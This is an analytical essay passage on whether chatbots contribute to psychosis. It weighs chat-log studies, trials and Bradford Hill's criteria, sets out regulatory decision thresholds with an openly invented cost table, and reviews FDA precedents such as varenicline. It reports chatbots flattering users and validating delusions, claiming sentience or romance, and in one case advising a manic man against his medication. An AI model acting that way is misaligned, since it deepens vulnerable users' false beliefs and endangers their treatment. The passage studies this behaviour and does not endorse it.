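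A chatbot's response to a single prompt reveals little about how it behaves over weeks of conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests should follow a whole dialogue because the risk builds up over many exchanges. It notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Au Yeung and colleagues report that in psychosis-bench, a test with 12-turn scenarios, every model reinforced delusions to some degree, and the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tracks day by day how each model interprets a situation as the simulated user's beliefs become more extreme.

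All these tests measure what a chatbot writes rather than anything about the person using it. Morrin and colleagues warn that two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. A bad response may have no effect on the calm person.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, from the logs of 19 users who were harmed or say they were. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic by the paper's definition, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. But that definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots do in almost any conversation. The study also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so it had no comparison group.

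The order of the messages is better evidence of mutual influence. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The paper notes that such messages could prolong the conversation or result from the user's absorption in it. A language model did most of the classification, and its labels matched the human majority's 78% of the time, which is good enough for identifying broad patterns but not for judging a particular message.

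Morrin and colleagues found a lower figure in the survey responses from the support group, where the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports that described delusions. The form had no question about validation, so some people may not have mentioned it. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that the chatbot agreed with the person in every chatbot-associated delusion.

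*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify a much larger sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic did not select them for harm. The software found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,100, and evidence that such a distortion had occurred in 0.048%, or about 700. If chatbots have 100 million conversations a day, the first percentage would mean 76,000 conversations a day with that severe potential.

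These percentages give a better idea of scale than the 19 logs, but they don't measure how common delusions are. A person can come to believe something false about a business plan or a partner without being ill. The software also could not detect what happened to users after the conversation, or whether they already held the same belief a week earlier. Sharma and colleagues add that distortions may have occurred in conversations where the software detected none.

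### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

Even a reasonable person can be misled by a chatbot that agrees too readily. Probability theory gives the rule for how much each agreement ought to change her mind:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)*

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a woman 80% of the time, whatever she tells it. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she has made a great discovery, which is odds of 1 to 9. She assumes that the chatbot would agree 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong, so each agreement doubles her odds and each disagreement divides them by three. After ten responses, eight of them favourable, she will put the chance at about 76%. After twenty, sixteen of them favourable, she will put it at about 99%. The responses give her no information about whether she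 is right, and her only mistake is to overestimate how much the chatbot's agreement depends on that.

Someone who gives too much weight to new evidence, as many people with psychosis do, would become certain even sooner. But the calculation explains only how a false belief can grow, not why it becomes fixed. The woman would still change her mind if a physicist showed her the error, whereas a delusion by definition persists despite such evidence.

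In the calculation, the chatbot's tendency to agree stays constant. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that it increases as the user becomes more convinced, because her earlier messages influence the chatbot's later ones. They simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, using one copy of GPT-4o-mini as the user and another as the chatbot. The simulated user's paranoia and the chatbot's increased each other, which shows that this feedback is possible between two language models. However, the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and they acknowledge that a simulated user reveals little about how people think.

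Randomised trials can test how chatbots affect people, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. Experiments cited in *Substance-induced manic psychosis* found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. This is the best evidence that a chatbot's agreement changes beliefs, though the participants were ordinary people with ordinary opinions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites a trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Together, these trials make it hard to argue that chatbot text has no effect on anyone's state of mind.

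Trials of heavy use provide limited evidence on whether chatbots contribute to delusions. Dohnány and colleagues mention two studies by OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence. One was a four-week randomised trial with about 1,000 participants. They were randomly assigned a kind of chatbot and conversation but chose how long to talk, so the link with heavy use could again reflect the kind of person who talks a lot. The trial was also too small and short to measure effects on psychosis directly, since at the background rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year, only about 0.02 first episodes would be expected. Any feasible trial will have to measure something that comes earlier, such as how certain people are of an odd belief and whether they would still consider evidence against it.

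### Studies that could separate cause from selection

The most useful studies would follow people over time, but researchers have barely begun to do them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, August 2026) found 119 relevant papers, including seven about AI psychosis, a group it describes as largely conceptual. *The Parallel Consultation*, from the same month, describes the evidence as case reports and media accounts, with no cohort data. In October, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Vanderbilt record search, still called for prospective studies that include chat logs.

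A *cohort study* would recruit chatbot users who are well, record their sleep, drug use and early symptoms, and wait to see who falls ill. It could show whether heavy use came before the symptoms. It could need a very large number of people unless it focused on heavy users or people already at high risk.

A *self-controlled study* needs only people who became ill, because it compares different periods in the same person's life. Suppose that 200 patients each share a year of chat logs, and that weeks of very heavy use make up 10% of that time. If use had nothing to do with the illness, about 20 of the 200 illnesses should begin in those weeks. If 40 began then, the rate in heavy weeks would be 2.25 times the rate in other weeks. Family history and personality could not explain the difference, because they stay the same all year. Sleeplessness could explain it, and so could the illness itself,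 since a person who is becoming manic may well stay up all night typing. The researchers would therefore have to find the first sign of illness in each log and count only the heavy use before it.

A *natural experiment* would use a change that users did not choose. When ChatGPT moved Ms. A from GPT-4o to GPT-5, it also moved many other people, whatever their state of mind. If a chatbot's agreement makes delusions worse, hospital admissions among heavy users should have fallen afterwards compared with admissions among non-users. The sycophantic update of April 2025 and its withdrawal days later could provide a similar test. But harm that builds up over a year of use would be spread across several versions, and the publicity in mid-2025 would affect how many cases doctors recorded.

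All three designs require linking data on chatbot use to medical records. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link the transcripts to later admissions and changes in medication. They also propose supervised experiments that compare more and less sycophantic settings. Hospitals could begin collecting transcripts without waiting for developers.

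### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, listed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. He did not regard any of them as proof or think a cause had to satisfy them all. For chatbots and delusions, the viewpoints help distinguish evidence that favours a causal link from evidence that would look the same without one.

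*Strength* is the size of the relative risk, which nobody has measured for chatbots and psychosis. The closest figure is the survey's odds ratio of 2.56, which is for symptoms rather than illness. Loneliness and poor sleep could plausibly produce an association of that size, but they could hardly have produced the tenfold difference in lung cancer between smokers and non-smokers.

For *consistency*, Hill wanted agreement between studies with different weaknesses. Reports from Denmark, Tennessee, London and an international support group are broadly similar, but they all begin with people who were already ill or believed that they had been harmed, so they could all be misleading in the same way.

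*Specificity* would mean that chatbots are linked to one distinctive illness. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a fairly typical picture of delusions, often grandiose, with few hallucinations. In the support group's reports, 58 of the 102 people with delusions had grandiose beliefs and 35 had persecutory ones, which would fit the influence of a flattering chatbot. But the 13-year-old girl did have hallucinations, and mania produces grandiose delusions without any chatbot. Hill gave little weight to a lack of specificity, because smoking causes several diseases.

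A cause has to come before its effect, a criterion Hill called *temporality*. Chat logs can establish that chatbot use came before a delusion worsened if they show the belief becoming more extreme, but they are much less reliable for establishing that it came before the delusion began. Ms. A already suspected that she was "supposed to find" something when she asked ChatGPT about her brother, and Bergson and colleagues judged that 18 of their 28 patients had symptoms before the chatbot amplified them.

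A *biological gradient* means that more exposure leads to more harm. In the survey, people who used chatbots more often had more symptoms, but we would expect the same gradient if symptoms led people to use chatbots more. Case reports rarely measure exposure well enough to test for a gradient. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes an entry for people at risk of psychosis whose intensity of exposure was "not systematically quantified".

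The case that chatbots contribute to delusions is strongest on Hill's criterion of *plausibility*, since chatbots often agree with delusional statements and agreement can make people more certain. But Hill warned that plausibility depends on the knowledge of the day, and people can easily think of mechanisms once a story is famous.

*Coherence* requires that a causal link not conflict with what we already know. John Torous observed that the expected wave of patients never came, which rules out a very large effect on the patients he sees, but no single doctor would notice a 10% increase in first episodes. Delusions have long been about the latest technology, which is compatible with either explanation.

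*Experiment* offers partial support, because chatbots have changed people's certainty in randomised trials, but no trial has measured delusions as an outcome. Some patients recovered after they stopped using chatbots, but this is weaker evidence because they received treatment at the same time.

The closest analogy is folie à deux, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusion, often because the other has more authority. It shows that a person can acquire a delusion through conversation. But a chatbot has no delusion of its own, and usually returns the user's idea in a more elaborate form.

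### Causing, worsening and shaping

Public discussion often skips over these gaps. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Dupré (2026) reported on a paper that drew on existing research. The article describes severe outcomes that "can be linked to" extensive use, but in the headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. Separating three claims makes much of the dispute clearer. A chatbot *causes* psychosis if the person would otherwise have stayed well. It *worsens* psychosis if the person would have been ill anyway, but less severely or for less time. It *shapes* psychosis if the person would have been just as ill but with different beliefs.

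The best argument that chatbots contribute to delusions begins with the logs, which record chatbots supplying new details, dismissing doubts and, in one case, advising a man with mania against his medication. The trials show that agreement can make people more certain. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* also cites research in which psychotherapy during the early phase of illness substantially reduced the number of people who became psychotic. If therapy can prevent a psychotic episode, conversations that reinforce delusions might bring one on, and a person can have such conversations with a chatbot for eight hours every night. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so it would be surprising if they had never made anyone worse.

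Those who suspect coincidence or selection can reply that all of this could be true even if chatbots caused no psychosis. Hundreds of users a day would have a first episode anyway. People who are becoming ill sleep badly, withdraw from friends and look for someone who will listen, so they would use chatbots heavily even if chatbots were harmless. Their chat logs would then be full of delusions, and a chatbot that tends to agree with users would agree with those too. Researchers then study the people who come forward because they blame the chatbot. Ms. A's relapse, with a less compliant model and little encouragement, is what we would expect if they are right.

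This reply is strong against the claim that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Bergson and colleagues classified only three patients at Vanderbilt as catalyst cases, none as co-author cases and one as fitting no category. The catalyst and co-author total is therefore three, not the four that the earlier percentages implied. Even those three classifications depend on how well the notes recorded earlier symptoms. The claim remains open, and the existing evidence cannot show that any such people exist.

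The reply that users were already ill is weaker when the claim is that chatbots worsen delusions rather than cause them. Telling someone that her delusion is true can harm her even if she was ill before she opened the chatbot, which is why psychiatrists generally avoid endorsing delusions. It is more likely than not that chatbots have made some people's delusions stronger or harder to treat, though nobody knows how many people or by how much.

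Chatbots almost certainly shape the content of delusions, because the logs contain beliefs about awakened chatbots that could not have existed without chatbots. This may add little harm when one grandiose idea replaces another. It matters more when the new belief is easier to act on, such as a belief that the user must rescue a conscious AI from the company that made it.

A chatbot could also make an illness start earlier. Someone who would have had her first episode at 30 might have it at 26 and lose four healthy years. A study that followed users and non-users until they were 40 could find the same number of ill people in both groups and miss the harm, unless the researchers also compared the ages at which people became ill.

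## Setting the threshold for each action

A regulator may never know for certain whether a chatbot causes psychosis, but she still has to decide what to do this year. Suppose she has read the evidence and puts the probability at 30%. That is high enough to justify some actions but far too low for others.

### The rule and a ladder of actions

Call the probability that the chatbot causes the harm *p*. If it does, acting brings a net gain of L, which is the harm prevented minus whatever the action costs. If it doesn't, acting costs C and achieves nothing. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when:

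*p × L > (1 − p) × C*

Rearranging this gives the action threshold:

*p > C ÷ (C + L)*

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) expresses this threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%.

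Suppose that, if the regulator's suspicion is right, the chatbot causes 10,000 psychotic episodes a year. The table measures everything in episodes, so a loss of 50 means harm to users, staff and the company that is as bad as 50 episodes. All the figures are invented, and each action causes the same loss whether or not the chatbot is to blame.

| Action | Yearly cost (C) | Episodes prevented if the chatbot is the cause | Net gain (L) | Threshold |
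|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs and investigate | 20 | 1,000 | 980 | 2% |
| Warn users during very long sessions | 50 | 500 | 450 | 10% |
| Make the chatbot less agreeable by default | 800 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 20% |
| Restrict use by people at high risk | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Withdraw the model | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

(Investigating prevents episodes only indirectly, by allowing the developer to find and fix a fault sooner.)

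At 30%, the regulator should take the first three steps but not the last two. Changing the default behaviour has an expected net gain of 400 episodes a year, while withdrawing the model has an expected net loss of 6,000. She can therefore consistently order the change and refuse to order the withdrawal on the same evidence.

The probability has to be for a harm of the size the table assumes. Chatbots have probably made some people's delusions worse, but the probability that one chatbot causes 10,000 episodes a year could still be below 50%.

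Each threshold also depends on which steps the developer has already taken, so the case for drastic action is strongest when the developer has refused to take the milder ones. If the new default behaviour prevents 4,000 episodes, only 6,000 remain. Withdrawing the model would then cause a loss equivalent to 9,000 episodes, which would not be worthwhile even if everyone were certain of the cause. If the new default also prevents 40% of the episodes among people at high risk, restricting their use would prevent only another 1,800, and the threshold for restricting it would rise from 50% to 83%.

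### Waiting for better evidence

The regulator could also put off her decision until she knows more. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for deciding when a doctor should order a test before choosing a treatment. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, she should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two, where the result could change what she does.

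Suppose a panel of experts could review the chat logs, and would blame the chatbot 80% of the time if it is the cause and 10% of the time if it isn't. A finding against the chatbot would then multiply the odds of causation by 8, and a finding in its favour would divide them by 4.5. The change in default behaviour has a threshold of 20%, so the review could affect that decision only if the current probability of causation is between about 3% and 53%. For example, the regulator would leave the chatbot alone at 1% even after an unfavourable finding, and would order the change at 70% even after a favourable one.

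Whether she should wait for a study depends heavily on whether she could undo the action. Suppose people will use the chatbot for five years, a study would settle the question after one year, and she is considering the restriction on people at high risk. If she can lift the restriction freely, she should impose it now at any probability of harm above 50%, then lift it if the study clears the chatbot.

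If she could never lift it, acting now instead of waiting a year would gain one extra year of L if the chatbot is the cause, but would cost five years of C if it isn't. The threshold becomes:

*5C ÷ (5C + L) = 7,500 ÷ (7,500 + 1,500) = 83%*

This is why reversible actions should have lower thresholds. The case for waiting is weaker when the study takes longer. If the study took four years, the threshold for a permanent restriction would be 56%, and if no study could ever answer the question, it would be 50% again. Waiting nine years for enough Danish records to detect a relative risk of 1.1 would in practice mean never acting on today's chatbots.

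Few actions are fully reversible. A developer can remove a warning overnight, but someone who has lost a chatbot companion may not get the same one back. Deleting logs is permanent, which is a good reason to keep them even when evidence of harm is weak, though a leak would be permanent too. Inaction can also be hard to undo. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) argues that interventions that would have worked early can fail once habits and market structures are established, though his evidence comes from university dropout rates.

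An action can also destroy the evidence about whether it was necessary. If the developer makes the chatbot less agreeable for everyone at once, researchers lose their comparison group. Changing it first for a randomly chosen half of users would delay protection for the others by a few months but provide a much better test than any case report. The delay seems worthwhile when the probability is close to the threshold.

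### Should the stakes affect the evidence?

In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill argued that scientists should judge evidence on its merits, whatever depends on the verdict, but that people who have to act will reasonably demand more evidence for some actions than for others. Slight evidence might be enough for them to restrict a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence might be enough to replace a workplace oil that probably causes cancer. But they would need very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy.

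Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, consider this passage more important than his famous list of viewpoints. They point out that keeping the status quo is also a decision, so uncertainty about the cause is not enough to justify inaction. But they think Hill chose his first example badly, because he assumed that taking the drug away would do no great harm and dismissed what the women wanted. They note the irony that Bendectin, a popular drug for morning sickness, was later withdrawn and then rehabilitated. A regulator who has never wanted to talk to a chatbot late at night could similarly underestimate how much a restriction would harm users.

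Some philosophers think the stakes matter even earlier, when a scientist decides whether to accept a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

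One objection is that scientists could just report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey (1956) defended the objection in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. We might be confident enough to give it to monkeys but not to children, so there is no single level of confidence at which we should accept that the batch is safe. The ladder of actions follows Jeffrey's approach by comparing one probability with five thresholds.

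But researchers also make risky choices long before they report a probability. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* gives the example of animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, where a laxer standard of statistical significance also means more false alarms and fewer missed harms. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. The raters at Vanderbilt had to make a comparable choice whenever they classified a chatbot as a catalyst or an amplifier, and a regulator who sees only their totals learns nothing about the borderline cases.

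Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable*, answer that letting social values set the standard of evidence invites wishful thinking and may end scientific debates too soon. Unless the two judgements are kept apart, the seriousness of the harm could also count twice. Suppose a researcher includes doubtful cases because psychosis is so terrible, and this raises her estimate from 15% to 25%. The regulator has already set a low threshold of 20% for the same reason. The regulator would then order a change that neither of them would have supported if each had known what the other had done. Researchers can't avoid the choices that Douglas describes, but they can publish their results under both a strict and a lax definition and leave the regulator to weigh the errors.

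### Precaution and its risks

The strong form of the *precautionary principle* requires regulating an activity that might be harmful, even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The principle has some appeal for chatbots because companies released them to hundreds of millions of people before anyone had studied their effect on psychosis.

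In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the principle's strong form as "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. A chatbot may worsen a delusion by going along with it, but ending the conversation may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. A regulator who had to prevent both possible harms could neither allow such conversations nor stop them.

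Defenders of precaution reply that it should be proportionate. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a version by the philosopher Daniel Steel, in which a precautionary rule specifies a kind of harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution. For example, a rule might require a developer to turn a feature off by default if several clinics independently report that it worsens psychosis. Steel requires *consistency*, meaning that the same rule must not also count against the precaution. The example rule would fail this test if several clinics also reported that turning the feature off had led to suicides. He also requires *efficiency*, meaning that a less burdensome precaution should be preferred to a more burdensome one. A regulator should not withdraw a model if making it less agreeable by default would be enough.

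This answers Sunstein's objection, but it makes the regulator examine the risks and costs on both sides, which is most of what she would have to do to set a threshold. She still doesn't need an exact probability, which is an advantage. Phillips and Goodman make a different objection, that precautionary principles typically just reverse the default. The regulator restricts a product until someone proves safety, instead of allowing it until someone proves harm, and in both cases she disregards evidence that falls short of proof.

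### What intervention costs

The benefits of chatbots are easy to undercount, because people helped by a chatbot have no reason to write to a register of harms. In the Danish psychiatric notes, apparently constructive use was almost as common as potentially harmful use. In the survey of young Americans, nearly half of those at elevated risk of psychosis regarded a chatbot as a therapist, and some of them may have no other therapist. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions hearing voices may cut off a person who is mentioning them for the first time.

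Needless crisis referrals are another problem. Suppose, as before, that OpenAI's system flags 560,000 people a week and that 400,000 of them are false alarms. Showing all of them a helpline number would do little harm. But if a trained person phoned each of them for ten minutes, the calls would take about 93,000 hours a week. That is full-time work for about 2,300 people, about 1,700 of whom would be calling users who didn't need help. Sending the police would be far worse, especially to someone who already believes they are under surveillance.

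Monitoring reduces every user's privacy. People who know they are being monitored for signs of illness may also stop mentioning their symptoms or switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. The monitoring would then miss their illness and prevent fewer episodes than the developer expected.

The main objection to restricting people at high risk is that it is paternalistic. Adults are free to do many things that are bad for them, and a psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself take away that freedom. The right people are also very hard to identify. In the American survey, the questionnaire put 26% of the less frequent users at elevated risk. Suppose that 44 in 100,000 people of that age have a first psychotic episode each year. Even if they all came from the elevated-risk group, only about one in 590 people in that group would fall ill in a given year, so restricting the whole group would needlessly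 take access away from the other 589.

It might be better to let people set their own limits while they are well. Someone who has recovered from mania could ask the chatbot to end every session at midnight and to ignore any request to change this for a week. Changing the chatbot's default behaviour is also less paternalistic than restricting access, because users never chose how agreeable it would be.

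### Who bears the errors and who has to prove what

A missed harm is a disaster for a small number of people and their families. A false alarm does a little harm to each of millions of users, and the developer loses revenue if people use the chatbot less. The developer and the families may therefore choose very different thresholds based on the same evidence.

Suppose that a developer bears the whole cost of each action but only a tenth of the harm from psychosis, perhaps through lawsuits and bad publicity. The 500 episodes that a warning would prevent then count as only 50, which is no more than the warning costs, so even an honest developer who was certain of the cause would have no reason to introduce it. Nor would the developer have reason to adopt a less agreeable default, which would cost it 800 to avoid a loss of 400. A regulator may err in the opposite direction, because the public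 will blame her for a death she failed to prevent but not for the support that lonely people lost. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such differences by weighting the harms of treatment according to the decision-maker's values, and doubling the weight in their formula doubles the threshold.

The formula does not favour the status quo, but in practice the outcome often depends on who has to produce the evidence. According to *Evidence-Based Public Health*, medicine keeps to existing practice until someone proves that a new treatment works and is safe enough. Public health usually assumes that things ought to change to prevent future harm, so it accepts a lower standard of proof. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* defends shifting the burden of proof because nursing home residents are highly vulnerable. That argument applies well to someone in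 the early stages of psychosis, but not to most chatbot users, so it supports protection for long and disturbed conversations better than limits on everyone.

The burden of proof matters more when one side holds the data. If a regulator can't act without proof and only the developer has the logs, the developer can prevent action by withholding them, even while calling for more research. *Evidence, rationality, and ignorance* describes calls for further evidence as a classic strategy of the tobacco industry. Such calls are often reasonable, so it helps to ask whether the evidence could change the decision and whether the company that wants it is willing to supply its share.

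Requiring developers to prove that their chatbots are safe would go too far. No new chatbot could meet that requirement, because a study would have to follow millions of people to detect a small increase in risk. Requiring developers to disclose what they know is much more practical. They could report how long people use each version and what their internal tests found, and let independent researchers study the logs on the developers' secure systems.

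If a developer refuses to share its data and gives no good reason, the regulator can reasonably suspect that the data are unfavourable and raise her estimate of *p*, as courts sometimes do with missing evidence. She should raise it only modestly, because privacy law or a pending lawsuit may also explain the refusal. But a modest increase could be enough to justify the less burdensome steps, and it would give the developer a reason to cooperate.

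### Where the formula is weakest

Experts may disagree widely about *p*. McClelland (2026) raises this problem in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, for proposals to protect AI systems that might be conscious. If the margin of error spans a threshold, nobody can be confident which side the true probability is on. For chatbots and psychosis, the problem is serious but limited. If specialists' estimates ranged from 12% to 40%, for example, they would all support keeping logs and warning users, and all oppose restrictions and withdrawal. They would disagree only about changing the default behaviour, which the developer could try on some users first.

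A single probability can also hide disagreement about the size of the harm. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the chatbot causes no episodes, a 15% chance that it causes 2,000 a year, and a 5% chance that it causes 40,000. The expected number is 2,300 a year. If the new default prevents 40% of them, it prevents 920, just over the 800 needed to justify the change. But 2,000 of the 2,300 come from the least likely possibility. A regulator in this position should disclose this, because her decision depends almost entirely on whether the 5% estimate is reasonable.

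The table also expresses privacy, loneliness and psychosis in one unit, which many people would say makes no sense. The regulator can partly avoid this problem by working backwards. Suppose scanning the conversations of 500 million users would prevent 2,000 psychotic episodes if the chatbot is the cause, and *p* is 30%. Scanning would then be expected to prevent 600 episodes, or one for every 830,000 people scanned. She can then ask whether preventing one episode is worth scanning that many people's conversations. People will still disagree, but they will understand the question. Anyone who thinks no benefit can outweigh the right to private conversation will rule out scanning, but can still use the formula to choose among the other actions.

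Very small burdens become a problem when they affect very many people. Suppose that the chatbot showed all 500 million users a five-second warning every week. Reading it would take them about 36 million hours a year, or 4,100 years. If an hour of reading warnings were as bad as an hour of psychosis, and an episode lasted a year, the warning would do as much harm as 4,100 episodes to prevent at most a few hundred. Hardly anyone would consider the two equally bad. If reading warnings were only a thousandth as bad, the harm would equal about four episodes. Nobody can measure the correct figure, but it would matter much less if the chatbot showed the warning only to the 2% of users with the longest sessions, which would reduce the burden fifty-fold.

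Benefits can be tiny and widespread too. *The appraisal of public health interventions* points out that trials large enough to detect such benefits are often impractical, though the intervention may still be worth its cost. It proposes relying on decision theory when there are strong grounds to believe the intervention works in the right direction. The grounds are fairly good for making a chatbot less agreeable, because experiments have found that flattery makes people more certain of their opinions. They are weaker for adding warnings, which might alarm someone who is already paranoid.

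If everyone accepted that chatbots cause some psychosis, the regulator would need a threshold for the rate of harm instead of its probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive such a threshold for patients who are known to have a condition but may not suffer its consequences. A doctor should treat them if the risk without treatment is greater than the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. Suppose that a limit on session length does as much harm each year as one psychotic episode per 100,000 users, and prevents a quarter of the episodes that chatbots cause. The limit is then worthwhile if chatbots cause more than four episodes per 100,000 users a year. At the background rate of 26.6, a relative risk of 1.1 would mean 2.7 extra episodes and a relative risk of 1.2 would mean 5.3. The limit would therefore be worthwhile at a relative risk of 1.2 but not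 at 1.1, and no existing study of chatbots could detect that difference.

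## What drug regulators did before they had proof

Drug regulators seldom have a conclusive study when they decide to act. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), the best evidence was case reports or something about as weak. Only 33 withdrawals (7%) had the strongest kinds of evidence, mainly randomised trials and systematic reviews. Reliance on case reports fell from 85% of withdrawn products launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the later figure covers only 26 products.

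Regulators were slow to withdraw drugs even when they acted on weak evidence. The median gap between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for products launched after 1960. The review also cannot show how often the decisions were right, because it omits the drugs that stayed on sale despite similar reports.

*The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* (Davies and Thomas, 2016) argues that case reports are unlikely to establish a cause unless the effect is extremely large, the event is very rare and the event is unrelated to the patients' other risks. Sudden liver failure in a healthy young person might meet those conditions, and liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawing drugs. Depression, suicidal thoughts and psychosis do not meet them, because they are common without the drug. Four American decisions about psychiatric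 side effects are therefore the closest precedents for chatbots.

### Varenicline

Varenicline, sold in the United States as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in 2006 and soon received reports of patients who had become hostile, depressed or suicidal. By November 2007 there were 116 reports of suicidal thoughts and 37 of suicidal behaviour, including 19 deaths, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Psychiatric, Suicide Risks Lead to Warning on Smoking-Cessation Drugs* (2009). Half of these patients had a history of psychiatric illness. An FDA official acknowledged that the drug's own effect was hard to judge because nicotine withdrawal can also make people depressed and agitated.

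In July 2009 the FDA nevertheless required a *boxed warning*, its most prominent kind, for two drugs that help people quit smoking, varenicline and bupropion. The FDA (2009) called the risk "small, but real", though the reports couldn't establish that. It didn't tell any group of patients to avoid either drug, and it ordered the manufacturers to run a large trial.

Better evidence arrived before the trial ended. The FDA's *Safety review update of Chantix (varenicline) and risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (2011) describes two studies of health records. In the first, 16 of 14,131 veterans who started varenicline were admitted to hospital for psychiatric reasons within 30 days, compared with 21 of an equal number who started nicotine replacement. In the second, which covered military patients and their families, there were 18 such admissions among 11,978 people who started varenicline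 and 16 among an equal number who started nicotine replacement.

The FDA kept the warning because the studies were too small to detect rare events and missed any that did not lead to a hospital stay. The criticism was fair because the veterans' results were compatible with anything from a 60% lower risk to a 46% higher one. But the case reports behind the warning had no comparison group. In 2014 Pfizer, which makes varenicline, asked the FDA to remove the warning, but the agency's advisers voted to wait for the trial, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*.

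The trial, known as EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. About half of them had a psychiatric disorder. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports how many had moderate or severe psychiatric events. Among smokers without a disorder, 1.3% of those on varenicline and 2.4% of those on the placebo had such an event. Among smokers with a disorder, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%.

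That last difference could be due to chance or could be a real increase of up to 3.6 percentage points, so the trial ruled out a large increase but not a small one. The trial excluded people whose illness was unstable or who were at high risk of suicide, and the two drugs' manufacturers paid for it.

The size of the benefit made the decision easier. According to the FDA (2016), 18% of smokers with a psychiatric disorder stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24 on varenicline, compared with 8% on the placebo. Treating 100 of these smokers would produce about ten extra non-smokers and perhaps two or three extra psychiatric events, most of them temporary. Even so, only 10 of 19 advisers voted to remove the boxed warning. The FDA removed it in December 2016, more than seven years after requiring it, but kept a less prominent warning.

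The agency may have been partly right about the other drug, bupropion. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a later review that draws mostly on the same trial, concludes that bupropion does increase psychiatric events. The reviewers think their result may differ because they also included mild events.

The alarm about varenicline, a drug that helps people quit smoking, caused harm. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) found that the number of veterans taking the drug fell by 69% in the year after an FDA advisory in February 2008, before the boxed warning. Prescriptions under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, fell by 38%. The veterans' health service had added its own precautions, including suicide-risk assessments, after newspaper stories and a hearing in Congress. Desai and colleagues estimate that the lower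 use led to about 20,500 fewer veterans quitting and potentially 454 deaths, though they accept that the number of deaths is uncertain.

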